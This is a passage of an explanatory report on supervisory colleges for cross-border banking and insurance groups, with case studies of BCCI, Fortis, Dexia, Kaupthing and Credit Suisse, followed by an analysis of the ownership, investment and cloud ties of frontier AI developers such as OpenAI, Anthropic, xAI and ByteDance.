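| Capital that supervisors require of a banking group and its subsidiaries, beyond the general minimum | Article 113 of Directive 2013/36/EU | Four months from the home supervisor's report on the group's risks | The home supervisor decides for the group, and each host for its own subsidiary |
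| Use of certain internal models by a banking group | Article 20 of Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 | Six months from a complete application | The home supervisor decides |
| Use of an internal model for an insurance group's capital requirement | Article 231 of Solvency II | Six months from a complete application | The group supervisor decides |

Before the time runs out, a supervisor can refer the dispute to the European Banking Authority (EBA) for banks or to EIOPA for insurers. The home or group supervisor must then wait. Under Article 19 of each authority's founding regulation (No 1093/2010 for the EBA and No 1094/2010 for EIOPA), the authority first acts as a mediator and sets a deadline for the supervisors to agree. If they still disagree, it can settle the dispute with a binding decision.

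The last column of the table shows how much power a host supervisor keeps when nobody asks for mediation. It can still set the capital requirement for the bank subsidiary it supervises. It has to accept the group supervisor's decision on an insurance model, but Article 231 lets it demand extra capital from a local insurer whose risks differ significantly from the model's assumptions.

EU law would also put the host with the 40 percent market share in a much stronger position if both countries were member states. Article 113 gives the supervisor of every EU subsidiary a part in the joint decision, however small the subsidiary is within its group. Article 116 lets the supervisors of significant branches take part in the college. Under Article 51 of the same directive, one reason to treat a branch as significant is that it holds more than 2 percent of the host country's deposits, regardless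 of its size within the group.

Supervisors from outside the European Economic Area can join an EU banking college if all the EU members agree that the outside supervisors' confidentiality rules are equivalent to the EU's. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision explains that these supervisors can contribute to the joint risk assessment and even help prepare joint decisions, but the outcome does not bind them. A joint decision about a bank with large subsidiaries in Paris, New York and Singapore therefore binds only some members of its college.

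Many EU matters need no joint decision, including whether an insurance group may produce a single ORSA document.

### How insurance colleges differ

In insurance, the group-wide supervisor has the role that the home supervisor has in banking. Under Article 248 of Solvency II, it chairs a college whose members include EIOPA and the supervisors of all the group's EU insurance subsidiaries. A small group of members can do some of the work, but the group-wide supervisor cannot exclude a subsidiary's supervisor on the grounds that the subsidiary is small. The Basel guidelines would allow that exclusion for a bank.

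The United States has no general federal supervisor for insurers, so several state commissioners can sit in the same college alongside foreign authorities. Section 7 of the NAIC model act lets a commissioner join a college when an insurer based in the state belongs to a group with international operations. The commissioner can also start a college and help decide its membership and functions. The Washington State Legislature's *Commissioner may participate in a supervisory college* enacts these powers, as does California's insurance code, according to FindLaw's copy. In banking, by contrast, the Basel guidelines leave the design of the college to the home supervisor.

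The model act lets a college be temporary or permanent, while the Basel guidelines describe colleges as generally permanent. The act also requires the insurer to pay the commissioner's reasonable expenses, including travel, which helps a state with a small budget attend meetings abroad. It expressly states that the commissioner does not transfer any authority to the college.

A US state can also be the group-wide supervisor of an internationally active group. In that case, Section 7.1 of the act lets the commissioner sign agreements with other authorities that clarify this role and provide a way to resolve disputes. Nobody can use such an agreement as evidence that a foreign company in the group does business in the state or is subject to its jurisdiction. Without that protection, a foreign affiliate might refuse to cooperate because it feared being sued in the state.

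When the lead state is not the group-wide supervisor, it passes the states' concerns to that supervisor. Under draft handbook text that the NAIC circulated in 2022, the lead state of an internationally active group should report significant findings to the group-wide supervisor through the college, a crisis management group or other means.

Under the same draft, examiners conducting a group-wide inspection of insurers would consider how the group manages its investments, claims, reinsurance, actuarial work and capital. If necessary, they would question people at the company that heads the group.

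### When a bank is close to failing

A college supervises a bank that is still working normally. A crisis management group, which includes other authorities as well as supervisors, usually plans for the bank's failure. For the most important banks, this group leads the work on a plan for resolution, an official process for dealing with a failing bank while keeping its essential services running.

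| | Supervisory college | Crisis management group |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the bank | Operating normally | Deteriorating, and possibly about to fail |
| Who takes part | Mainly supervisors | Supervisors and other authorities, such as those that would carry out a resolution |
| Main work | Shared understanding of the bank's risks | Resolution plan and, in some countries, the recovery plan |
| Which banks have one | Internationally active banks | Global systemically important banks and some others |

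The crisis management group does most of its work before any crisis. The college should hand responsibility to it when the bank deteriorates so far that it may no longer be viable, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision acknowledges that this point is not always clear. The home supervisor decides when the bank has reached that point, and may be tempted to wait because news of the handover could frighten depositors.

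Many banks have no crisis management group. Some countries set up resolution colleges to do similar work for these banks. Where there is neither, the supervisory college should write a crisis preparedness plan that sets out what home and host supervisors, central banks, finance ministries and deposit guarantee schemes would each do. The college should also keep an emergency contact list and may maintain a current chart of the bank's legal entities. Supervisors need that chart quickly in a crisis to see which company owes money to whom and which country's law applies.

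The host with the 40 percent market share may be outside both the core college and the crisis management group, because its subsidiary adds little to the group's risk. The guidelines advise the home supervisor to keep such hosts informed about the planning and, as far as possible, about the main parts of the plan. They also note that secrecy laws may prevent the home supervisor from sharing information once a crisis begins. The host therefore has good reason to prepare its own plan for keeping the subsidiary's payments running without the parent's help.

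## Have group reports and colleges caught trouble in time?

Official inquiries into several large failures suggest that a host supervisor is wise to prepare its own emergency plan in case the college does not help. In some cases, supervisors never understood the group they were watching. In others, they had much the same information but disagreed about it, or agreed that a bank was in trouble but could not make it change.

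The cases below are all banks, although Fortis also owned insurers. Depositors can withdraw their money on demand, so a bank can collapse in days, while an insurer usually pays its claims over years. AIG was an unusual insurer because many of its counterparties could demand cash at short notice. The bank cases are therefore better evidence of how colleges perform under time pressure than of how they would handle the slow decline of an ordinary insurer.

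### BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company in Luxembourg, banks incorporated in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its main offices in London. No single supervisor saw the whole group, so several formed a college for it in the late 1980s. In July 1991, after evidence of massive fraud emerged, authorities in several countries closed most of its operations.

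The British government asked a senior judge, Lord Justice Bingham, to investigate. His witnesses included BCCI's auditors, its majority shareholders from Abu Dhabi, and bank regulators from the United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates, according to a Commons debate in Hansard (1992). According to a government statement to the House of Lords, also in Hansard (1992), Bingham criticised the Bank of England for being slow to impose a suitable supervisory regime and for relying too long on Luxembourg to take the lead. He also found that supervisors, auditors and shareholders should have communicated better.

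BCCI was legally based in Luxembourg but did little of its business there. A college can only combine what its members know, and BCCI's college may also have made it easier for each supervisor to assume that another was checking the whole group. The government blamed the losses on the criminals who ran the fraud. Bingham accepted that a bank founded in 1992 could hardly have taken BCCI's form or lasted as long.

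Depositors waited nine months after BCCI's closure for the first payments from the deposit protection scheme, which came in April 1992. The court adjourned the hearing on winding up BCCI's main British operation three times, according to the Bank of England.

### Fortis and Dexia

Much of the official evidence on 2008 comes from BIS's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group*, which a working group of the Basel Committee wrote. (BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee.)

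Fortis was a Belgian-Dutch banking and insurance group that was important to the financial systems of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The Belgian supervisor coordinated its supervision and had shared information with its Dutch counterpart for years. In 2007 Fortis joined two other banks in buying ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, and in 2008 it struggled to pay for its part. In June investors began to doubt its plans. By the last week of September, large clients were withdrawing deposits and other banks had stopped making it overnight loans.

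The three governments quickly agreed to put money into Fortis together. According to *European Banking Union C* (Metrick 2019), the deal collapsed when the Netherlands reversed course and nationalised Fortis's Dutch assets. Belgium then raised its stake in the Belgian bank to 99 percent and agreed to sell 75 percent to the French bank BNP Paribas. A Brussels court suspended that sale in December because Fortis's shareholders had not voted on it. The shareholders first rejected the transactions, and the sale closed only in May 2009, on new terms.

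The BIS group found that the Dutch and Belgian supervisors, despite their long relationship, had assessed the situation differently and disagreed about how urgent it was. The two authorities already had the regular contact and shared information that a college is meant to provide, yet they did not reach the same conclusion about a bank that each of their countries might have to pay for. This casts doubt on whether colleges can be expected to prevent such breakdowns.

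Dexia, a Belgian-French bank with a large business in Luxembourg, got into trouble in the same weeks, but the three countries' governments rescued it jointly. It raised €6.4 billion in new capital from public and private investors in the three countries. On 9 October 2008 the governments agreed to guarantee its borrowing together, with Belgium covering 60.5 percent, France 36.5 percent and Luxembourg 3 percent. They had a formula to start from, because the shares were based on how much of Dexia each country's institutional investors and public authorities owned. The BIS group concluded that a cross-border rescue takes longer than a national one but is feasible if the home and host authorities clearly support the group together. Dexia still needed a second rescue in 2011.

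### Kaupthing

Kaupthing was one of three large Icelandic banks that failed in October 2008. It operated in 13 jurisdictions and had assets of €58.3 billion at the end of 2007, several times Iceland's yearly output. It earned about 70 percent of its operating profit abroad and attracted foreign savers with high interest rates on internet accounts.

Host supervisors received reassurance until almost the last moment. On 8 October, Kaupthing told the German supervisor that its German branch would receive €400 million in cash. Iceland's supervisor claimed that the bank would give the branch enough to cover all deposits. The next day, Iceland's supervisor took control of Kaupthing, and the German supervisor froze the branch's payments. Kaupthing's Luxembourg subsidiary had also told its supervisor that Iceland's problems would not affect it, but a court there suspended its payments that same day.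 The Icelandic officials may have believed what they said, but a host supervisor that relied on them lost time it could have used to protect local depositors.

On 8 October the British supervisor decided that Kaupthing's London subsidiary no longer met the conditions for operating as a bank, and asked a court to put it into administration. The government moved the subsidiary's internet deposits to another bank the same day.

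This protected savers in Britain but left others exposed. The London subsidiary had a subsidiary on the Isle of Man, and about half of that bank's balance sheet was a claim on its London parent. An estimated 10,000 depositors had about £840 million in the island bank. Only about £100 million of their funds remained on the island, while more than £590 million of the bank's assets were stuck in the United Kingdom. The island's government announced it would spend up to £150 million, or 7.5 percent of the island's yearly output, on partial compensation.

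The island's supervisor needed to know more about events in London than in Reykjavik. Colleges depend mainly on the home supervisor to pass information, so exchanges between two hosts can easily be neglected. The BIS group recommended that hosts talk directly where companies in a group have large claims on one another. It also concluded that a bank can become too big for its home country to supervise effectively or to rescue. A college offers little protection against this, because it relies on the home supervisor to lead. AIG's college had a similar weakness under the OTS.

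### Credit Suisse

By 2023, colleges had had more than a decade to learn from these failures. That spring, four banks with combined assets of more than $1 trillion, Credit Suisse and three US regional banks, failed or had to be rescued, according to *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026), a summary from the BIS's training institute, the FSI. Credit Suisse had all the structures that the Basel guidelines recommend, and Swiss authorities have published unusually detailed accounts of what happened.

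*Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), by the Swiss supervisor FINMA, describes how Credit Suisse's supervisors worked together. The core college included the US Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority. Its members were in touch at least once a month in normal times and met in person twice a year. A second college covered Asia and the Pacific, and a general college brought together all the bank's supervisors at least once a year. Credit Suisse also had a crisis management group.

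FINMA knew for years that Credit Suisse had serious problems. It gave the bank its worst risk rating in 2020. Between 2018 and 2022 it conducted 108 on-site reviews and recorded 382 points on which the bank had to act, 113 of them high-risk or critical. From 2012 it completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank. FINMA presents these figures as proof of its efforts and of the limits of its legal powers. They are also evidence that a supervisor can find hundreds of faults without getting a bank to change.

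The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) similarly found that FINMA had made ample use of its tools but the bank had made little progress. FINMA repeated some demands for several years and very rarely turned its expectations into formal rulings.

FINMA had also helped to hide a weakness in the group's main bank, Credit Suisse AG. A coming change in accounting law would have affected the bank's capital through the value of its subsidiaries, and in 2017 FINMA allowed it to cancel out that effect with a "regulatory filter". FINMA expected the filter to be worth about CHF 8 billion, but it came to CHF 15.3 billion when the bank first applied it at the end of 2019. Without it, the bank's capital ratio would have fallen from 10 percent then to 5 percent in the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum.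 The committee concluded that the filter obscured the bank's true position and spared it from raising capital when that might have been easier. Solo capital requirements normally reveal a weak company inside a strong group, but the filter FINMA allowed made this bank's solo ratio look stronger than it was.

Once the crisis began, the authorities moved faster.

| Date | What the authorities learned or did |
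|---|---|
| June 2022 | The Swiss National Bank begins checking Credit Suisse's liquidity daily |
| Summer 2022 | FINMA begins intensive meetings of the crisis management group |
| 3 August 2022 | FINMA, the central bank and finance officials discuss the bank in their joint crisis committee for the first time |
| 23 August 2022 | The finance minister and the heads of FINMA and the central bank receive a briefing in their steering committee |
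| October 2022 | Customers withdraw more than CHF 100 billion; core college members are in contact almost daily; FINMA starts drafting a restructuring order |
| November 2022 | FINMA values the bank for a possible resolution; two US authorities join the crisis management group |
| 15 March 2023 | After further withdrawals, Credit Suisse asks the central bank for emergency cash |
| 18 March 2023 | Members of the crisis management group receive near-final resolution documents |
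| 19 March 2023 | UBS, the other large Swiss bank, agrees to take over Credit Suisse |

The crisis management group had prepared a bail-in, in which the authorities wipe out shareholders and turn certain bonds into new shares, so that investors rather than taxpayers absorb the losses. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reports in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) that under this plan Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday 20 March with core capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The foreign authorities involved told the Board that they had been ready to support the plan.

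The Swiss authorities chose the merger instead. They doubted that a bail-in would restore confidence in the bank and feared it could spread panic in unstable markets. UBS paid Credit Suisse's shareholders CHF 3 billion in its own shares, and holders of about CHF 16 billion of the bank's riskiest bonds got nothing. The central bank lent more than CHF 88 billion in emergency cash, and the government guaranteed up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's possible losses. Credit Suisse had repaid the loans that carried a state guarantee by the end of May, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August.

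The early meetings were useful. FINMA gave foreign authorities translated drafts of its legal documents and went through its valuations with them. Over the months, it cut the time it would need to carry out a resolution to five days. But important participants joined late. The plan would have converted bonds held by US investors into shares, and the conversion had to comply with US securities law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission joined the crisis management group only in November 2022, partly because its commissioners first had to accept the group's cooperation agreements. Its staff still saw legal difficulties in carrying out such a bail-in over a weekend.

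Authorities outside the group had to deal with the consequences too. After the Swiss wrote off the riskiest bonds, the Bank of England, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the EU's Single Resolution Board issued statements to reassure investors in similar bonds elsewhere. The Financial Stability Board suggested informing more foreign authorities in future, especially those in Asia, where markets open first.

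A college also could not make up for gaps in Swiss law. By 2018 at the latest, FINMA and the central bank had called for a public liquidity backstop, a state-guaranteed source of cash for a bank in resolution. The government did not settle the backstop's main features until spring 2022, and had to create it by emergency decree during the rescue.

The Financial Stability Board concluded that the international framework for dealing with failing banks is sound, because it gave Switzerland a workable alternative. This reading is generous, since the Board consulted the authorities that had handled the failures on its review, and nobody has tested whether the plan would have worked. In its press release, the Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) blamed years of mismanagement at the bank, found no official misconduct that had caused the crisis, and credited the authorities with preventing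 a global crisis. On this evidence, the supervisors caught the trouble early enough to prepare for the bank's failure. They had also identified its causes years earlier, but could not get the bank to fix them.

### What supervisors report about their own colleges

Case studies cover only a few banks, but the Basel Committee has also reviewed colleges in general, first in a July 2015 progress report (Basel Committee, 2015). From that review, it identified information sharing, joint risk assessment and crisis preparation as needing more work, then surveyed its members about them in detail. It published the results in its *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017), which lists more than 60 banks with colleges, including Credit Suisse.

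| Subject | Where practice had improved by 2017 | What remained hard |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Members received more information and generally found it relevant | Agreements were not legally binding; supervisors hesitated over requests that gave no clear reason |
| Joint risk assessment | The vast majority of home supervisors carried out some form of it | Members had different accounting rules, methods and timetables; hosts were unsure whether their input affected the result |
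| Crisis preparation | Most members thought their colleges had at least partly put the Committee's principle into practice | Most home supervisors had no formal procedure for passing information between the college and the crisis management group, and many lacked staff |

Home supervisors were more satisfied than host supervisors, especially with crisis preparation. Most hosts believed they had important or somewhat important information about a possible crisis, but most also rated their contribution to discussing it as limited or nonexistent. A host might know, for example, that local depositors would panic at the first rumour about the parent, but have no chance to say so. Some hosts also thought home supervisors had not clearly explained what they wanted from hosts.

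Hosts gave their lowest ratings to colleges whose home supervisors did not also run crisis management groups. This matters for smaller cross-border banks, which often have a college but no crisis management group. Hosts that attended every other year or less often were less satisfied than those that attended every year. The Basel Committee suggests that irregular attendance weakens hosts' commitment, but dissatisfaction could also cause irregular attendance, since a host that learns little at meetings has less reason to travel to them.

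The survey shows where members are frustrated, but it is weak evidence that colleges work. The respondents were grading arrangements they run or belong to, and the Committee did not compare their answers with what later happened to the banks. The complaints are more informative than the overall approval, because home supervisors had little reason to invent staff shortages, or hosts to understate their own role.

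### Why home and host supervisors hold back

Better meetings would resolve some of these complaints, but not the underlying conflict of interest. The BIS group concluded that national interests are most likely to drive decisions in a crisis, particularly if countries have not agreed in advance how to share losses.

A host can protect local creditors by ring-fencing, which means making a subsidiary keep its cash in the country or making a branch hold a minimum amount of assets there. This can push the rest of the group closer to failure. For example, if a parent bank is in difficulty, ring-fencing can block its foreign subsidiary from sending cash that could help.

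| | Host lets the cash go to the parent | Host keeps the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the group fails | 30% | 60% |
| Host country's loss if it fails | 20 | 5 |
| Home country's loss if it fails | 100 | 100 |
| Host country's expected loss | 6 | 3 |
| Home country's expected loss | 30 | 60 |
| Expected loss of both together | 36 | 63 |

The host does better by keeping the cash, even though this doubles the chance of failure and makes the two countries together much worse off. The home supervisor can foresee this, so even if both supervisors do their jobs honestly, it has a reason to delay the bad news in the hope that the bank recovers. The host knows that the home supervisor may delay, so it has a reason to lock up the cash at the first rumour.

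A promise to share losses could change the result. If the home country agreed to pay 15 of the host's loss of 20 after a failure, the host's expected loss from letting the cash go would fall from 6 to 1.5, less than the 3 it expects to lose by keeping the cash. The home country's expected loss would be 34.5 instead of 60. Both would gain, provided the host believed that the home government would pay foreigners just after its own bank had failed.

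The BIS group considered a broad agreement of this kind unlikely in the short term. Its members disagreed about the opposite approach, in which each country makes banks keep separate capital and cash within its borders from the start. The group recommended a middle course, in which authorities expect ring-fencing in a crisis, make sure that local companies can withstand it, and bring their national laws on failing banks closer together.

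The failure of Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, in September 2008 had given host supervisors good reason to be wary. The group consisted of 2,985 legal entities in about 50 countries. Its London investment firm relied on the US holding company for cash, and lost that funding when the holding company filed for bankruptcy. Courts and administrators then dealt with the group's companies in separate proceedings, with little coordination.

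Supporters of colleges can accept all this and still argue that colleges help build mutual trust, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision describes as one of their purposes, alongside exchanging information. The Credit Suisse case supports this more modest argument. People who had talked every month could start talking every day, and foreign authorities had time to study the resolution plan and prepare to recognise it.

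The authorities supervising Fortis knew one another too, yet they still split its rescue along national lines. The difference may be who would have paid. Credit Suisse had more than CHF 50 billion in bonds and other instruments that could absorb losses, so the foreign authorities had less reason to seize local assets. Fortis needed money from several governments at once. Regular contact seems to help most when it is already settled who will bear the losses.

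### Why prevented failures are hard to count

Any record based on official inquiries is biased against colleges, because governments investigate banks that collapse. If a college notices that a parent and its subsidiary are each counting on the other's dollars, and the bank corrects its plans, the public will probably never hear about it because the discussion is confidential. Even the supervisors cannot know whether the bank would otherwise have failed.

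Comparing banks that have colleges with banks that don't would not show whether colleges prevent failures. Supervisors set up colleges for large international banks, which can get into kinds of trouble that a local savings bank cannot. Colleges might therefore appear to make failure more likely even if they made it less likely. Comparing the years before and after 2008 would not isolate the effect of colleges either, because governments also raised capital requirements and wrote new laws on failing banks in the same period.

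Filings such as Form F and the ORSA are similarly hard to judge, because a warning that helps prevent a failure can look like a false alarm. Suppose a state reads 100 Form F reports, finds a serious warning in ten of them, and persuades eight of those groups to fix the problem in time. The other two fail, as do two groups whose reports contained no warning. A researcher who compared only the reports and the failures would conclude that the reports missed half the failures and that eight of the ten warnings were false alarms, when those eight had led groups to fix real problems.

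A fair test would therefore have to record what supervisors did after each warning. Outside researchers cannot easily run one because Form F reports and ORSA summaries are confidential, but state regulators could run one through the NAIC. They could match each group that later got into serious trouble with a similar group that did not, then ask analysts who did not know the outcomes to grade the earlier reports. They would also need to count the cases in which a supervisor stepped in and the trouble went away. They would still have to judge whether the supervisor would have found the problem anyway, through an ordinary examination or a call from a rating agency.

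## How are frontier AI developers tied to other companies?

In insurance and banking groups, financial trouble spread through specific links between companies, such as AIG's guarantee of its derivatives unit. Frontier AI developers also have large debts and long contracts, but they share assets that banks do not have, including unreleased models and model weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone with a copy run the model. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, both listed their shares in 2026, so their public filings now describe many of these links.

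### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The foundation appoints and can remove the operating company's directors. It held shares worth about $130 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

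Microsoft's stake was slightly larger, at about $135 billion. In their joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI put the stake at roughly 27 percent of the operating company, counting everything that could convert into shares. Without OpenAI's latest funding rounds, it would have been 32.5 percent. Any shares OpenAI has issued since would reduce Microsoft's percentage further.

The contract gave Microsoft much more than a 27 percent shareholder would normally get. Converge Digest reported that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models until 2030 or until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is verified, whichever comes first (Fortune, 2025). The companies counted models meant only for internal use among these methods, and Microsoft's separate rights to model weights continued. Microsoft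 could therefore legally get access to unreleased models without a majority of votes or directors.

OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In the same deal, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, so OpenAI could sign large contracts with other cloud providers.

### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its listing, two bodies share control:

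- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to gain power once enough founders leave.

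After Anthropic's listing, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google held 13.4 percent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These shares have no votes, but they generally become voting shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon also has notes that could raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all, but a 12 percent cap currently limits conversion. The cap presumably uses a different measure from the 14.6 percent, since Amazon would otherwise already exceed it. Amazon chose not to waive the cap for the listing, which suggests that the cap protects Amazon's interests at least as much as Anthropic's independence.

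Both investors also rent computing power to Anthropic, as does Microsoft. All three sell Claude, Anthropic's model, to their own cloud customers.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money put into Anthropic | About $18 billion | About $33 billion, including $10 billion at the listing | $5 billion committed in late 2025, and part of a $26 billion share sale at the listing |
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | $44.9 billion |
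| Competing models it sells | Nova | Gemini | OpenAI's models, among others |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes the $276.2 billion in the middle row whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the cloud providers deliver it. Spread evenly, the Amazon and Google contracts alone cost about $27.5 billion a year. Anthropic can afford that at its current size, with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it would owe the same amount if revenue fell. Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, compared with about $131 billion on hand.

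Some suppliers depend heavily on Anthropic. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts with each supplier's revenue. The contracts were worth about 39 percent of revenue each for Broadcom and Akamai, 63 percent for SpaceX, and 23 times revenue for Nscale, a smaller data centre company. If Anthropic could not pay, companies with no ownership stake in it would therefore be harmed.

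Cape Fear Advisors also found that outsiders have trouble tracing these links. It counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, only four of which appear by name in both sides' 2026 filings. Anthropic's list of major shareholders and related parties depends on voting shares, so a supervisor who relied on it would miss Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two most important partners.

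### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders. Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023. Google belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of the votes at the end of 2024 through shares with ten votes each. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's managers had spent years negotiating for more independence, including a separate legal structure, but that Google had ended the talks without granting it. Alphabet's published accounts cover the whole company and do not show what Google DeepMind spends on safety.

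xAI became part of a larger company more recently. It bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), the company treated both deals as mergers between businesses that already had the same controller, Elon Musk. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after its listing and to choose a majority of the board through his Class B shares, which have ten votes each. By mid-October, going by the share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), Class B made up 39 percent of all shares but had 87 percent of the votes.

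Tesla, another of Musk's companies, bought $2 billion of xAI's preferred stock shortly before SpaceX took over xAI, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX has since disclosed that it is considering combining with Tesla, which would make Tesla part of the same group as xAI rather than an outside investor.

SpaceX also supplies Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors. Anthropic said in a statement on the website of its investor GIC that it would use chips in SpaceX's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres. If SpaceX ran short of capacity, it would have to choose between running its own models and serving a customer that provides a large part of its income.

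### ByteDance and its foreign affiliates

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, has its parent company in the Cayman Islands and most of its staff in China. Seed, its team for large AI models, also has labs in Singapore and the United States, so research can move between countries within the company.

In 2021 a company backed by the Chinese state bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. TikTok has said that ByteDance needed this arrangement for a Chinese news licence and that it has no effect outside China. A search for large shareholders would still miss this investor because its stake is so small.

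In January 2026 ByteDance placed the data and algorithm security of TikTok's US business in a joint venture, in which it kept 19.9 percent. That is just below the 20 percent at which a 2024 US law treats Chinese ownership as control. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX took 15 percent each, and Americans hold most of the board seats. ByteDance no longer controls the venture, but the venture still depends on it. The recommendation algorithm that the venture retrains on US data came from ByteDance, and other ByteDance companies still run advertising and online shopping for TikTok in the United States.

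### What can pass along each kind of tie

These links fall into five kinds. No statute uses this exact list, and one company can have several kinds of link to the same developer, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic.

| Kind of tie | Examples | What can pass along it | Can the developer see it? | Can the developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned subsidiary | Anthropic's chip-leasing company | Weights, unreleased models, staff, debts, a breach | Yes, if its internal controls work | Usually, because it appoints the directors |
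| Controlling parent | OpenAI Foundation; Alphabet; SpaceX | Decisions on releases, safety staff and budget; demands for unreleased models | Often only after the parent has decided | Rarely |
| Minority investor | Amazon and Google at Anthropic; Microsoft at OpenAI | Commercial pressure; weights or research if a contract allows it | Mostly, because it signed the contract | Yes, but it may lose funding |
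| Cloud or distribution partner | Amazon, Google, Microsoft; SpaceX for computing only | Weights, customer and pricing data, a breach, a loss of computing power | Partly, because the partner runs the machines | Partly, through encryption and contracts |
| Foreign affiliate | ByteDance's companies in Singapore and the United States | Weights, research, staff, orders from another government | Partly, because local law may forbid disclosure | Only within local law |

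A developer has the most control over its own subsidiaries, but it can still end up owing their debts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom, and that Anthropic can pay the rent with up to $42 billion of its own notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9 percent annual interest, or 13 percent if issued during what the contract calls a breach period, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter. After five years, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 billion on a $1 billion note at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. The subsidiary's cash payments alone would therefore greatly understate the cost of the lease.

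A controlling parent can cut a subsidiary's safety budget, move its researchers to product teams or set its release dates, and the subsidiary has no legal way to refuse. At xAI, spending on safety competes with rockets and satellites for SpaceX's money. But a parent can also make a developer more careful. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can require OpenAI to delay a release, so safety staff can appeal to someone above the business's managers.

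Minority investors can put pressure on a developer through the conditions they attach to their funding. Nolan (2026) reports that in April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. Rijo reports that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets and that Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. If Anthropic delayed a model for further safety tests, it might miss a revenue target and lose some of the money. Outsiders can't tell how strong the incentive to avoid such delays is, because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts.

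Cloud partners have more practical access. A cloud company normally has to run a model's weights on its own machines to sell the model to its customers. The developer can encrypt the weights and limit who can handle them, but it relies on the partner's security staff and may learn of a breach only when the partner reports it. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud partners can see its prices on their platforms and may learn things that help them build competing products. The partners may also put their own computing needs first. Anthropic would find it hard to leave them because their marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

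A foreign affiliate exposes a developer to the authority of a second government. A court or security agency there could order the affiliate to hand over model weights and forbid it to tell its parent. The developer's best protection is to keep the weights out of that country, though this would also limit what its researchers there can do.

### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying these partnerships in January 2024, when it ordered the companies to provide documents. Its staff published the results in January 2025 as *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. They covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, and found that:

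- the cloud companies received large equity stakes and some rights to share in the developers' revenue;
- they gained consultation, control and exclusivity rights, which differed from deal to deal;
- the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services;
- the partners shared computing power, models and sensitive technical and business information.

The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, raise the cost of switching cloud providers, and give the cloud companies information that their competitors lack. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Two of the five commissioners dissented in part.

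Anthropic's 2026 filings support much of this. In its prospectus, the company describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as simultaneously its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when the study began, said in November 2026 that the stakes create the deep conflicts regulators had worried about. Her view is consistent with the study she started, but Anthropic has a different reason to mention the conflicts, since shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a known risk.

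Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether each partnership counted as a merger that it could investigate. Under UK law, a partnership can count if one company has material influence over the other, a fairly low level of control that means it can affect the other's commercial policy.

| Partnership | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024 | No material influence |
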